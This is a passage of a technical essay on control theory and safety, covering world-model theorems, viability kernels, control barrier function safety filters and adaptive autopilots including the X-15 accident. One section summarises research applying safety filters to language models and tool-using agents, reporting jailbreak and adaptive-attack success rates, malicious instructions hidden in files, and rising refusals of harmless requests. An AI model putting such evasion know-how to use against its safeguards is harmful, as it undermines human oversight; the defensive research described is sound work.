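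This result covers target ranges directly and, unlike the 1970 theorem, applies to every good regulator, because it requires very little of a model. A doorstop that holds a door open also counts as a good regulator, and the only belief ascribed to it, which never changes, is that things are in the region where the door stays open. Virgo and colleagues accept this example and call such a model trivial. At the other extreme they place a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The beliefs ascribed to a regulator depend partly on the observer, who chooses the good set and the region, so a different observer might ascribe different ones.

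The theorem guarantees that an AI with a few setpoints can be described as having beliefs, but it doesn't show that the AI could predict anything outside its routine. The thermostat's two beliefs wouldn't help anyone work out what happens if someone opens a window. The guarantee is the same for a general agent. Any difference lies in how much the agent's beliefs vary with what it observes, which the theorem doesn't measure.

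### Reading a world model out of an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a much more demanding definition. The environment has finitely many states, and each action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability. A *world model* is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, accurate to within a stated error. Anyone who has one can simulate the environment and plan in it.

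The agent receives a goal and acts on it. Goals consist of steps such as "eventually reach this state" or "reach that state next", combined in sequence or as alternatives. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. They then show how to recover the probabilities from the agent's choices.

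Suppose a pump starts with probability 0.7 when someone presses its button, and an agent must press it ten times, turning the pump off between presses. If the agent first turns left, it succeeds when the pump starts at most *r* times; if it first turns right, it succeeds when the pump starts more than *r* times. When *r* is 6, the chances of success are 35 per cent on the left and 65 per cent on the right, so a perfect agent turns right. When *r* is 7, they are 62 and 38 per cent, so it turns left. From this switch, an observer can infer that the pump's probability of starting is between about 0.65 and 0.74, without asking the agent or looking inside it. More presses would narrow the interval.

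An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. The general bound on the error of the estimate is

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For the pump, with *δ* = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent reveals the probability to within about 0.02 at depth 10,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover, because a small absolute error can be many times the probability itself.

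Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the error bound gave no guarantee. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, although an environment with 20 states is very small.

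The original proof applies only to agents that see the full state and never randomize. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions. If an agent randomizes, its knowledge can still be estimated from its choices, though less precisely, provided *δ* is below one half. Both proofs show that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

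The result doesn't extend to every agent with a goal. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that an agent pursuing only goals for the very next step can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, since it needs to know which action is most likely to succeed but not how likely. The result also doesn't apply to an AI that only ever holds one temperature at one setpoint, because it accepts no other goals and so can't be offered the choice between turning left and turning right.

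An AI that can pursue many goals over many steps still needs a world model, even if those goals are limited. Every goal in the theorem is already bounded, because the agent either reaches the required states or it doesn't, and no outcome counts as better than success. The agent needs a world model because of the range and depth of its tasks. The theorem's goals differ from regulation in one way. Keeping a quantity in range forever is an "always" condition, and the theorem uses only "now", "next" and "eventually". But a general assistant that can bring a factory, a budget or a network to whatever values its user names, through long sequences of steps, comes close to the agent in the proof.

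Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could improve safety by extracting the world model from a capable agent and checking the agent's plans against it. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. But an accurate world model is also enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, so an agent that learned one to meet modest targets also has the knowledge to pursue more ambitious ones.

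## When can a system be guaranteed to stay within its limits?

A car is travelling at 20 m/s toward a wall at the 100 m mark, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. Its only limit is that its position must not exceed 100 m. An ultrastable regulator would wait until the car came near that limit, say at 95 m, and then try a different action. Even if it braked fully from there, the car would hit the wall at nearly 19 m/s. To stop in time, the car must start braking by 60 m, while its position is still well within the limit.

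Control theorists calculate in advance the states from which a regulator can still keep the system within its limits, and allow only actions that keep it in those states. This approach replaced the rule of reacting when a limit is near.

### The edge of the safe set

The basic condition goes back to the mathematician Mitio Nagumo in the 1940s. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set by a function *h* of the state *x* that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. A system that starts in the set stays there for ever exactly when

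d*h*/d*t* ≥ 0 at every state where *h*(*x*) = 0.

In words, wherever the system touches the edge, it must be moving inward or along the edge. Its behaviour deeper inside doesn't matter, because a continuous path cannot leave the set without crossing the edge. (The theorem also needs smooth dynamics and an *h* whose slope is not zero at the edge.)

For the car, the obvious choice is *h* = 100 − *p*, the distance from position *p* to the wall. This distance changes at the rate −*v*, where *v* is the speed, so the condition fails at the wall for any car still moving forward. Better brakes would not help, because they would still take time to reduce the speed. The designer therefore needs a smaller safe set that takes speed into account. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) does this for cars that follow one another by adding a second condition on how fast the safety margin may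 shrink.

### The viability kernel

Nagumo's theorem describes a system that follows a fixed law. *Viability theory*, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, adds a regulator that can choose among actions. Its central concept is the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system within its limits forever. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) points out that a system starting outside the kernel fails within a finite time, whatever the regulator does.

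The car's kernel takes only a few lines to derive. Under full braking from speed *v*, the car stops after *v*/5 seconds. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/10 metres. Braking later or more gently would take it further. It can therefore stop in time exactly when

*p* + *v*²/10 ≤ 100.

At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 40 m, so the car must start braking by the 60 m mark. At 80 m, a car doing 10 m/s is in the kernel because it can still stop before the wall, but a car doing 20 m/s is not. Braking triggered at 95 m prevents a collision only at speeds up to about 7 m/s.

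The boundary of the kernel passes Nagumo's test. Let *h* = 100 − *p* − *v*²/10, and let *b* be the braking. Then

d*h*/d*t* = *v* × (*b*/5 − 1),

which is zero under full braking. The car then moves along the edge of the kernel and comes to rest at the wall. With any weaker braking *h* becomes negative and a crash is certain, although the car is still within its limits.

Ashby defined survival by the essential variables alone, so by his definition the doomed car counts as surviving until it crashes. A kernel can be empty. If a heater is too weak for a blizzard that never ends, no course of action will keep the room warm, even if it is warm now. The kernel also excludes every state from which the regulator cannot avoid Ashby's "lethal" discontinuities, but only if whoever computes it knows that they exist.

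### Changing an action as little as possible

Nagumo's condition applies only at the edge, so a regulator that relied on it could do nothing until the last moment and then brake as hard as possible. A *control barrier function* extends the condition to the whole safe set. In its simplest form it requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* × *h*,

where *α* is a positive constant. The margin *h* may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, so it can approach zero without crossing it. The function *h* qualifies as a control barrier function if some available action satisfies this inequality in every state.

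Engineers use the inequality to build a *safety filter*. Another controller, which may be a person or a neural network, proposes an action. The filter passes it on unchanged if it satisfies the inequality and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. Formally, it chooses the action *u* that minimizes

‖*u* − *u*_proposed‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* × *h*.

With *α* = 1 per second and the kernel's *h*, the car's filter requires *b* ≥ 5 × (1 − *h*/*v*). The table shows this requirement for a car travelling at 20 m/s.

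| Position (m) | Margin *h* (m) | Least braking the filter permits (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | None, and the car may accelerate by up to 2.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 5 |

If the driver brakes at 1 m/s² at the 50 m mark, the filter raises this to 2.5 m/s², but it leaves braking of 4 m/s² unchanged. A larger *α* delays the intervention and makes it harsher. With *α* = 5, the filter does not forbid acceleration entirely until 56 m.

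This filter never requires more braking than the car can deliver, because its *h* describes the kernel. Designers usually don't know the kernel and start from a simpler rule, which may be impossible to obey. Suppose the speed in m/s must never exceed half the remaining distance in metres. This rule permits 20 m/s at the 60 m mark, but obeying it from there would take braking of 10 m/s². Changing "half" to "a quarter" reduces the required braking to 5 m/s², but the car must then start slowing at the 20 m mark. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides tests that detect such conflicts in advance for linear plants, and its examples include a point mass like this car.

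Ames and colleagues note that, in practice, the inequality helps the system recover from noise. If noise pushes the system slightly out of the safe set, *h* is negative and the inequality forces it to rise, which brings the system back. For the car, this works only if the designer draws the edge of the safe set some way inside the kernel. Just outside the kernel, the inequality requires stronger braking than the car can produce.

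A filter's guarantee depends on a model of how actions change the state, an estimate of the present state, and bounds on the errors in both. Suppose the road may reduce the braking to 4 m/s², the brakes respond half a second late, and the readings may be off by 2 m for position and 1 m/s for speed. In the worst case the car is doing 21 m/s. It travels 10.5 m before the brakes respond and another 55 m before it stops. Allowing for the position error, it must brake when the position reading is about 32 m, not 60 m. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s is 200 m, so the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes from the start. A guarantee computed for a dry road does not cover this case. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter must meet the control loop's deadlines and have a fallback for when its optimization fails.

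A system can also stay within its limits without reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies filtered systems that come to rest away from their goal, get stuck in a cycle or move away without bound. For example, a robot whose goal is directly behind an obstacle may stop safely in front of the obstacle and stay there.

### What it costs to find the kernel

Few plants have a kernel that can be written as a short formula. The standard algorithm for computing the kernel starts with all the states within the limits and deletes every state from which no action leads to a remaining one. It repeats this until no more states need to be deleted. As *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) explains, a computer cannot do this with arbitrary sets, so in practice engineers divide the state space into a grid.

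A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 states for two variables, 10 billion for five, and 10²⁰ for ten. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five variables unless the plant splits into independent parts. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* reports approximations that handle six to ten variables for special classes of plant. A coarse grid may also cause the computed kernel to include unsafe states, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025).

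*Reachability analysis* finds the same boundary from the other side, by looking for the states from which failure is unavoidable. These form the *backward reachable tube* of the failed states. One way to compute it is to give each state the value

*V*(*x*) = the largest, over all policies, of the smallest distance to failure along the path from *x*.

A negative *V* means every policy ends in failure. When a plant has too many variables to compute *V* on a grid, engineers can train a neural network to estimate it, but the guarantee then depends on the network's accuracy.

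Knowing a small part of the kernel is often enough. A car that has stopped before the wall can stay there forever, so a filter only needs to check that, after the proposed action, there is still a plan for stopping the car in time. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) calls this a predictive safety filter, and *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) notes that many robots can reach a state where they can safely remain by slowing down. The filter may reject a safe action because it fails to find a plan, but this only reduces performance, not safety.

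### A penalty large enough for a maximizer

Designers often subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the system fails, instead of adding a filter, and hope that an agent that maximizes the total will avoid failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which this works. If the agent starts in the kernel, its actions have deterministic results, and every path outside the kernel fails within some time *T*, then there is a finite penalty *p** above which every reward-maximizing policy stays in the kernel. Such a policy also collects as much reward as any policy that stays within the limits, and raising the penalty further does no harm.

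The proof compares life inside and outside the kernel. The agent discounts the future, so that a reward at time *t* counts with weight e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* measures how far ahead it looks. Outside the kernel it can collect reward at some highest rate *R* for at most a time *T* before the penalty *p* arrives. Its total is therefore at most

*Rτ*(1 − e^(−*T*/*τ*)) − *p* e^(−*T*/*τ*).

Inside the kernel it can always get at least some amount *V*_min, which doesn't depend on the penalty. Leaving is never worthwhile once the first quantity is below the second, which happens when *p* exceeds

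*p** = (*Rτ* − *V*_min) e^(*T*/*τ*) − *Rτ*.

The exponential can make the required penalty enormous. In one of their examples, a robot drives on a shelf that takes 5 seconds to cross. It loses a point per second until it reaches the far end, but a badly designed reward gives it a point per second while it falls off the near end. With *τ* = 1 second, a penalty of about 4.4 is enough if the fall lasts 1 second. A 5-second fall requires about 295, and a 10-second fall about 44,000, because an agent that looks one second ahead gives little weight to a crash ten seconds away. It is therefore better to penalize the earliest state from which failure is certain. In the car example, the penalty should be for leaving the kernel rather than for hitting the wall.

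The penalty needed to keep a system within its limits also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching the right orbit, a penalty of 1 was enough. When they rewarded it for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could then earn reward before crashing or drifting out of range.

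The theorem does not extend to limits that permit some risk. In another of their examples, an agent can take a profitable action that leads to failure, and the designer tolerates this with probability 0.1. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the agent has no preference about how often to take it, so no penalty reliably produces the probability the designer wanted. Massiani and colleagues also leave open whether any finite penalty is safe when a neural network represents the policy or the values. A network's estimates for states inside and outside the kernel are not independent, so a heavy penalty on one side can distort the estimates on the other. Nearly every AI system trained by reinforcement learning uses such a network, so the theorem explains why penalties can work in these systems but does not guarantee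 that they will.

### What are the state and the limit of a language model?

The car's state was two numbers and its limit was a wall. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) surveys systems in which a language model proposes commands to a robot and a barrier filter corrects them before they reach the motors. The state and limit are just as clear in these systems, because they belong to the robot and the model is one more controller. They are harder to identify when the text itself must be regulated.

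A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) define the system's state as the latest token's hidden state at the model's 20th layer. Their limit is a score of 0.5 from an offensive-language classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. A second network learns to predict from the hidden state how close the text will come to that limit. This prediction is an estimate of the reachability value *V*. When the predicted value is bad, the filter tries small changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the best predicted value.

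On the model Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98 per cent of the completions that turned out to be offensive and 25 per cent of those that did not. Across models, its warnings came 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. Steering gave an acceptable result for 85 per cent of the prompts that would otherwise have led to offensive text on Qwen2-1.5B, but only 54 per cent on Falcon-7B. The classifier that set the limit also scored the results, so these figures measure how well the method satisfies the classifier. Steered text can be inoffensive but useless, as in one answer that included a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

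A more basic difficulty is that the state in viability theory has to include everything that affects what happens next. The next token depends on a record of all the earlier ones, but Karnik and Bansal leave this record out because it grows with the text. Two texts could therefore share a "state" and have different futures, in which case no set of such states is a true kernel.

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a control barrier function at the same layer. A neural network learns the limit, which is a boundary between hidden states from safe and unsafe responses. In training, every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, even the harmless ones. The filter changes each step from one hidden state to the next as little as the barrier inequality allows. Averaged over nine kinds of attack, the share of attempts that drew a harmful answer fell from 51 to 0.8 per cent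 on Ministral-8B and from 24 to 0.7 per cent on Qwen2-1.5B. But an attack that adapts to the defence succeeded 20 per cent of the time on Ministral-8B, 25 per cent on Qwen2-1.5B and 53 per cent on Gemma-2-9B.

This filter acts after the hidden state has crossed the learned boundary, and a larger *α* pushes the state back harder. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising *α* from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25 to 3 per cent. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 29 to 77 per cent, and the score on a general knowledge test fell from 56 to 38 per cent. Tran and colleagues say that setting *α* to 0.01 preserves the models' abilities. Most of their results support this, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on a mathematics test still fell from 25 to 13 per cent. Their theorem concerns the learned boundary in the space of hidden states. Protection from harmful text therefore depends on that boundary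 being in the right place, and an adaptive attacker searches for places where it isn't.

Text can cause harm without looking harmful. In an example from *Human-AI Safety* (2024), an assistant's advice is dangerous because it fails to specify a microwave-safe bowl. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the limit by outcomes. Its shopping agent must keep a cart under $50, and its driving agent must not hit anything or leave the road. A small language model reads a description of the situation and learns in a simulator how close the agent will come to failure if the agent acts as safely as it can from then on. The shopping agent can remove at most five items before checkout, so a cart is outside the kernel if it would still cost too much without its five most expensive items. The filter kept seven of eight test carts within budget.

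In the driving task, Pandya and colleagues' filter reached the goal safely in 77 per cent of runs, compared with 85 per cent for a filter that knew the car's true position. They also tested a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a collision, and paired it with a recovery policy that had reached the goal in 82 per cent of runs when it drove alone. The pair did little better than the unprotected agent because the monitor, like the trigger at 95 m, raised the alarm when it was too late to recover. Their own filter predicts further ahead, but it overestimates its ability to recover and can learn only about dangers that the simulator contains.

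Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, come closest to a guarantee, by making the state very small. Their agent works on a file system, and the state is a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is in a protected directory, whether it can write there and whether it has confirmation. The limit is that no harmful, irreversible call may occur. From logs of past work they estimate how each type of call changes the facts, with a margin for error. They then compute the worst probability of harm that any controller could cause within a task:

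*V*ₖ(*s*) = the largest expected value of *V*ₖ₋₁(next *s*), over all permitted calls and all probabilities consistent with the logs.

*k* is the number of calls left, and *V* is 1 once harm has occurred. The filter forbids calls, state by state, until this probability is below a chosen budget, which was 5 per cent in the file-system test. If the logs contain no example of a call in a given state, the filter allows for every result the designer has listed as possible and blocks the call if any of them could end in harm. The logs came from a careful agent that had never gone near the hazards, so a rival method that relied on the logged frequencies gave the hazards a probability of zero, certified the system as safe, and let an adversarial controller cause harm every time.

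Baheri and Wei put seven controllers behind the filter, six of them built on language models, and hid malicious instructions in some of the files. None of the 1,050 runs with the filter ended in harm, whereas up to 85 per cent of a controller's runs did without it. One model's success rate rose from 3 to 39 per cent because, after the filter blocked a call, the model went back and got the confirmation it had skipped. The certificate holds for any controller, so a company could replace the language model without computing a new certificate.

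It does require the few facts to capture everything relevant to what happens next. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test detected the gap in four of the seven cases it could check. They stress that passing the test would not prove a set of facts complete. They also assume that the agent can stop safely at any moment and hand over to a person. This is reasonable for an agent that edits files, but not for a car, which needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s.

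## What happened when self-adjusting regulators were put in real machines?

Ashby claimed that an ultrastable autopilot could be connected to an aircraft's ailerons at random. He based this on a comparison with an ordinary autopilot, which, if wired in reverse, increases a small roll and keeps doing so "to the very end". He expected a homeostat in its place to increase the roll too, but only until the roll was large enough to move its switches. The switches would then step through other connections until one brought the plane level.

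The weakness of this method is the time it takes. Suppose a wrong connection doubles the angle of bank every second, the switches act at 45 degrees, and each trial lasts three seconds. Half of all random connections are wrong. If the first new one is wrong, the bank goes from 45 degrees to 360, a complete roll, before the second trial begins.

The engineers who built self-adjusting autopilots in the 1950s had an easier problem, because they knew which way the ailerons would roll the aircraft, though not how strongly.

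### The X-15's gain changer

A control surface works by pushing on air, so its effect depends on the air's density and the aircraft's speed. The X-15 rocket plane flew from thick air to the edge of space and back in about 12 minutes. The airflow's pressure on its surfaces ranged from nearly zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A regulator's *gain* is the size of its response to a given error. A gain high enough to work in thin air would make the plane overcorrect and swing back and forth in thick air.

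One of the three X-15s carried Honeywell's MH-96, a controller that adjusted its own gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked. The pilot used the stick to command a rate of pitch or roll. A simple electrical network converted this command into the smooth response that a well-behaved aircraft would give. The controller multiplied the difference between that response and the aircraft's actual one by the gain, and used the result to move the control surfaces.

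A second, slower loop set the gain. Since a loop begins to oscillate when its gain is too high, the "gain changer" measured the oscillation and kept the gain just below the point of trouble. In the reconstruction by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, it calculated

*y* = |filtered control signal| − *k*_set,

where the filter passes only frequencies near those at which instability starts. The gain fell when *y* was positive and rose when it was negative. So the MH-96 had two loops like the homeostat's, and its slow loop was itself a setpoint-seeking system, with the size of a small wobble as the regulated quantity. Unlike the homeostat, it adjusted a single number for each axis of rotation and always had a direction in which to move it.

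The self-adjusting regulator worked well for most of 65 flights. Its designers did not need accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics, and pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere. When engineers coated one horizontal stabilizer with half an inch of experimental material, the aircraft's handling did not change.

But wobble is only a sign of instability, and other things could add to it or hide it. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's own movements looked like oscillation, so the gain dropped when the pilot might need it most. Slack in the mechanical linkages hid small movements, so the gain drifted too high and the controls shook once a larger movement took up the slack. Worst of all, a large command could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation that should have lowered the gain. On two flights this left the plane briefly uncontrollable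 in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all their movement.

### 15 November 1967

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash that killed Major Michael Adams as the only loss of crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The timeline comes from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr).

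One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wing-tip pod began to arc. Nobody had tested the motor for high altitude. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the computer and instruments, and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, which resist unwanted rotation. The ground controller acknowledged the reports and kept telling him he looked "real good".

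While rocking the wings for an experiment, Adams banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift to the right. At the flight's peak of 266,000 feet, it pointed about 15 degrees off course. His main attitude instrument was in a special mode for precise tracking, and his corrections suggest that he read it as if it were in its usual one. The drift continued until the plane was flying sideways, and it went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

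After three turns Adams got out of the spin and into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began a *limit cycle*, an oscillation that keeps itself going, and drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, 26 degrees a second. The gain rises to its maximum in thin air and has to come down as the aircraft descends into thicker air, but the saturated loop prevented that. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the limit cycle began.

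Barshi and colleagues conclude that the untested motor started the accident, and that the accident progressed because neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control alerted Adams to the danger. They judge that he would very likely have survived if the ground had abandoned the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. They also conclude that loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. The adaptive controller therefore didn't cause the spin, but it broke up the plane after Adams had recovered. According to NASA's history of the flight, the original accident board recommended installing a heading indicator in the control room and screening pilots for vertigo.

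Dydek and colleagues give the control system a larger role. In their simulation, one of the two tail surfaces loses 80 per cent of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated plane drifts about 15 degrees off its heading, leaves its path near the peak, spins and falls into a limit cycle. This is suggestive, but the loss of effectiveness represents an electrical fault whose exact effect they did not know. The simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive wing rocking and the recovery from the spin, and it did not include a misread instrument or a ground controller.

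### The MIT rule

The MH-96 had no proof of stability behind it, and neither did its main rival. Hovakimyan lists the "MIT rule" among the schemes that engineers tried for autopilots in the 1950s. The designer writes down a *reference model*, an equation for how the plant ought to respond, and lets the regulator change a parameter *θ* so as to shrink the error *e*, the plant's output minus the model's:

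d*θ*/d*t* = −*γ* × *e* × ∂*e*/∂*θ*.

The constant *γ* sets the speed of learning. This is the gradient method used to train neural networks, applied while the machine is running.

The gradient gives the effect of *θ* on the error once the plant has had time to respond. If *θ* changes about as fast as the plant does, the regulator corrects for a value of *θ* that it is no longer using, and it can hunt (oscillate instead of settling).

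Take a plant that obeys *y*″ + *y*′ + *y* = *k* × *u*, where the primes mark rates of change and the unknown strength *k* happens to be 1. The reference model is the same equation with the command *r* on the right, and the regulator sets *u* = *θ* × *r*. Under a constant command the model's output settles at *r*, and the error then obeys

*e*‴ + *e*″ + *e*′ + *γr*² × *e* = 0.

Its solutions die away only if *γr*² is less than 1. With *γ* = 0.1, a command of 3 gives 0.9 and the regulator learns correctly, but a command of 3.5 gives about 1.2 and the error grows without limit. A test pilot who used only small commands would not have seen this instability.

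### A proof of stability

In 1966 the British engineer Patrick Parks replaced the MIT rule with one derived from a method of the Russian mathematician A. M. Lyapunov. The method is to find a quantity, rather like the energy of a swinging pendulum, that is zero when the system is in the desired state, positive otherwise, and never increases. If such a quantity exists, the system's errors can't grow without limit. Parks chose his learning rule so that such a quantity would exist.

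Lavretsky (2024), in *Adaptive Control*, teaches the method with an aircraft's roll. Let *y* be the roll rate and *u* the aileron angle, and suppose

d*y*/d*t* = −*a* × *y* + *b* × *u*,

where *a* and *b* are unknown but *b* is positive. The reference model is d*y*ₘ/d*t* = −3*y*ₘ + 3*r*. The regulator uses two gains, *u* = *k*ᵣ × *r* − *k*ᵧ × *y*, and some ideal pair of gains would make the plant match the model perfectly. The learning rule is

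d*k*ᵣ/d*t* = −*γ* × *r* × *e* and d*k*ᵧ/d*t* = *γ* × *y* × *e*.

Now define

*V* = *e*²/2 + (*b*/2*γ*) × (sum of the squared distances of the two gains from their ideal values).

When one works out the rate of change of *V*, every term containing an unknown gain cancels, leaving

d*V*/d*t* = −3*e*².

*V* never rises, so the error and the gains stay bounded. If the commands are also bounded, a further step shows that the error goes to zero. The MIT rule lacked this guarantee, which holds for any learning speed and any size of command. The gains may not reach their ideal values. By 1980 several groups had extended such proofs to linear plants of any known order.

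The requirement that *b* be positive rules out Ashby's autopilot, because reversed ailerons make *b* negative. *V* then no longer measures distance from success, and the rule pushes the gains the wrong way. In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum found a learning rule that works for either sign by trying both directions with ever larger gains. That is perhaps as close as a theorem has come to Ashby's claim, but the swings before the system settles can be violent, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they stay within what an aircraft's wings can withstand.

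### The lag that nobody modelled

In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein tested the proven rules on a plant that was very slightly wrong. The designer believes that the plant is d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + 2*u*, for which the ideal gains are *k*ᵣ = 1.5 and *k*ᵧ = 1. In fact the command *u* first passes through a fast lag, such as any real actuator has:

*v*″ + 30*v*′ + 229*v* = 229*u* and d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + 2*v*.

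The lag settles about fifteen times faster than the plant and would be hardly noticeable with the ideal gains. But because of it, the real plant becomes unstable once *k*ᵧ passes about 17, although the plant in the designer's model is stable for every positive *k*ᵧ.

Rohrs and colleagues applied the command

*r* = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1*t*).

At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, the real plant delays a wave by exactly half a cycle. With any fixed gains, its response at this frequency is therefore either in step with the command or exactly opposed to it. The reference model lags the command by about 79 degrees, so no fixed gains can make the plant match it. Because the error never vanishes, the gains keep adjusting until *k*ᵧ rises past its limit and the system diverges.

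A disturbance can also make the loop unstable, without any unusual command. If *r* is held at 2 and a ripple of 0.5 sin(16.1*t*) is added to the output, the ripple appears in both *y* and *e*. Their product, which drives *k*ᵧ, therefore contains the square of the ripple, which is never negative. If the ripple in the output has amplitude *A*, *k*ᵧ rises by *γA*²/4 a second, averaged over a cycle, while *k*ᵣ rises with it and keeps the average output on target. With *γ* = 1 and *k*ᵧ starting at its ideal value, the loop goes unstable after about 75 seconds. Rohrs and colleagues found that output disturbances of any frequency, even constant ones, could push the gain up in this way.

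The proofs were correct, but they assumed that the designer knew the order of the plant, which no one knows exactly for a physical machine. Critics objected that 16.1 radians per second was a carefully chosen frequency. That objection is fair for the command but much less so for the disturbances.

### The price of the repairs

One remedy is to stop learning whenever the error is small. In the ripple example, a *dead zone* that ignores errors below 0.6 would keep the gains constant. The dead zone in effect gives the learning process a target range instead of a setpoint, so an error inside the zone can persist indefinitely. The designer must also know in advance how large the disturbances can be.

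Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović instead let the gains leak, by subtracting a small multiple of each gain from its rate of change. The leak stops the slow climb, but it also pulls correct gains toward zero, so some error remains even without a disturbance. Another method, *projection*, confines each gain to a fixed interval. A cap of 10 on *k*ᵧ would keep it below the ceiling of 17 for Rohrs's plant. But to choose that cap, the designer needs some idea of the ceiling, and hence of the dynamics left out of the model.

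Varied commands also help, because fewer wrong gains then fit the data. But the designer has to keep disturbing a machine that might otherwise fly level, while avoiding the frequencies at which the model is wrong.

Modern designs combine several of these precautions. For the X-15, Dydek and colleagues start with a conventional controller, whose gains are worked out beforehand for many flight conditions, and add a learning part that only has to correct the remaining error. They calculate how much of the error comes from control surfaces that have reached their limits and exclude it from the learning, because changing the gains could not remove it. In simulation, this controller completes the mission despite the 80 per cent loss. But the test covers one fault in one simulated aircraft, and the real accident also involved misleading instruments and a silent ground crew, so the result does not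 justify their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with this controller.

Each newer guarantee has its own conditions. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, prove that their system stays bounded if commands change slowly enough. Gibson and Annaswamy design a controller for a hypersonic vehicle as if the airframe were rigid, then test it with a flexing airframe and time delays. Such tests are needed because the usual safety margins in flight control, the amounts of extra gain or delay a loop can tolerate, apply to linear systems. Dydek (2007) points out in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* that a controller is not linear while it is adapting, which is when the aircraft is most likely to be in difficulty.

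NASA returned to adaptive control for its Space Launch System rocket, adding a simple adaptive element to a fixed-gain controller. The element raises the gain when the error is excessive and lowers it when unwanted frequencies appear. NASA (2015) reports that an F/A-18 jet flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories in 2013 to test the design.

### Limits that remain without learning

Regulators that do not adapt can have the same problem. The standard optimal regulator for a linear plant with random noise, known as LQG, estimates the plant's state from noisy readings and acts on the estimate. If it could measure the whole state directly, it would be guaranteed to stay stable even with an actuator half as strong as expected, or many times stronger. In 1978 John Doyle showed that LQG has no such guarantee when it relies on estimates.

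Doyle's proof is an example with two variables:

d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w* and d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₂ + *u* + *w*,

where *w* is noise and the sensor reads *x*₁ with noise of its own. The regulator minimizes the average of *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*². Let *σ* be the strength of *w* relative to the sensor noise. If *q* and *σ* are both 60, the gains of the optimal regulator and of its estimator all come to 10, and the loop is unstable if the actuator's strength exceeds its assumed value by a factor of

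1 + 1/(10 × 10) = 1.01.

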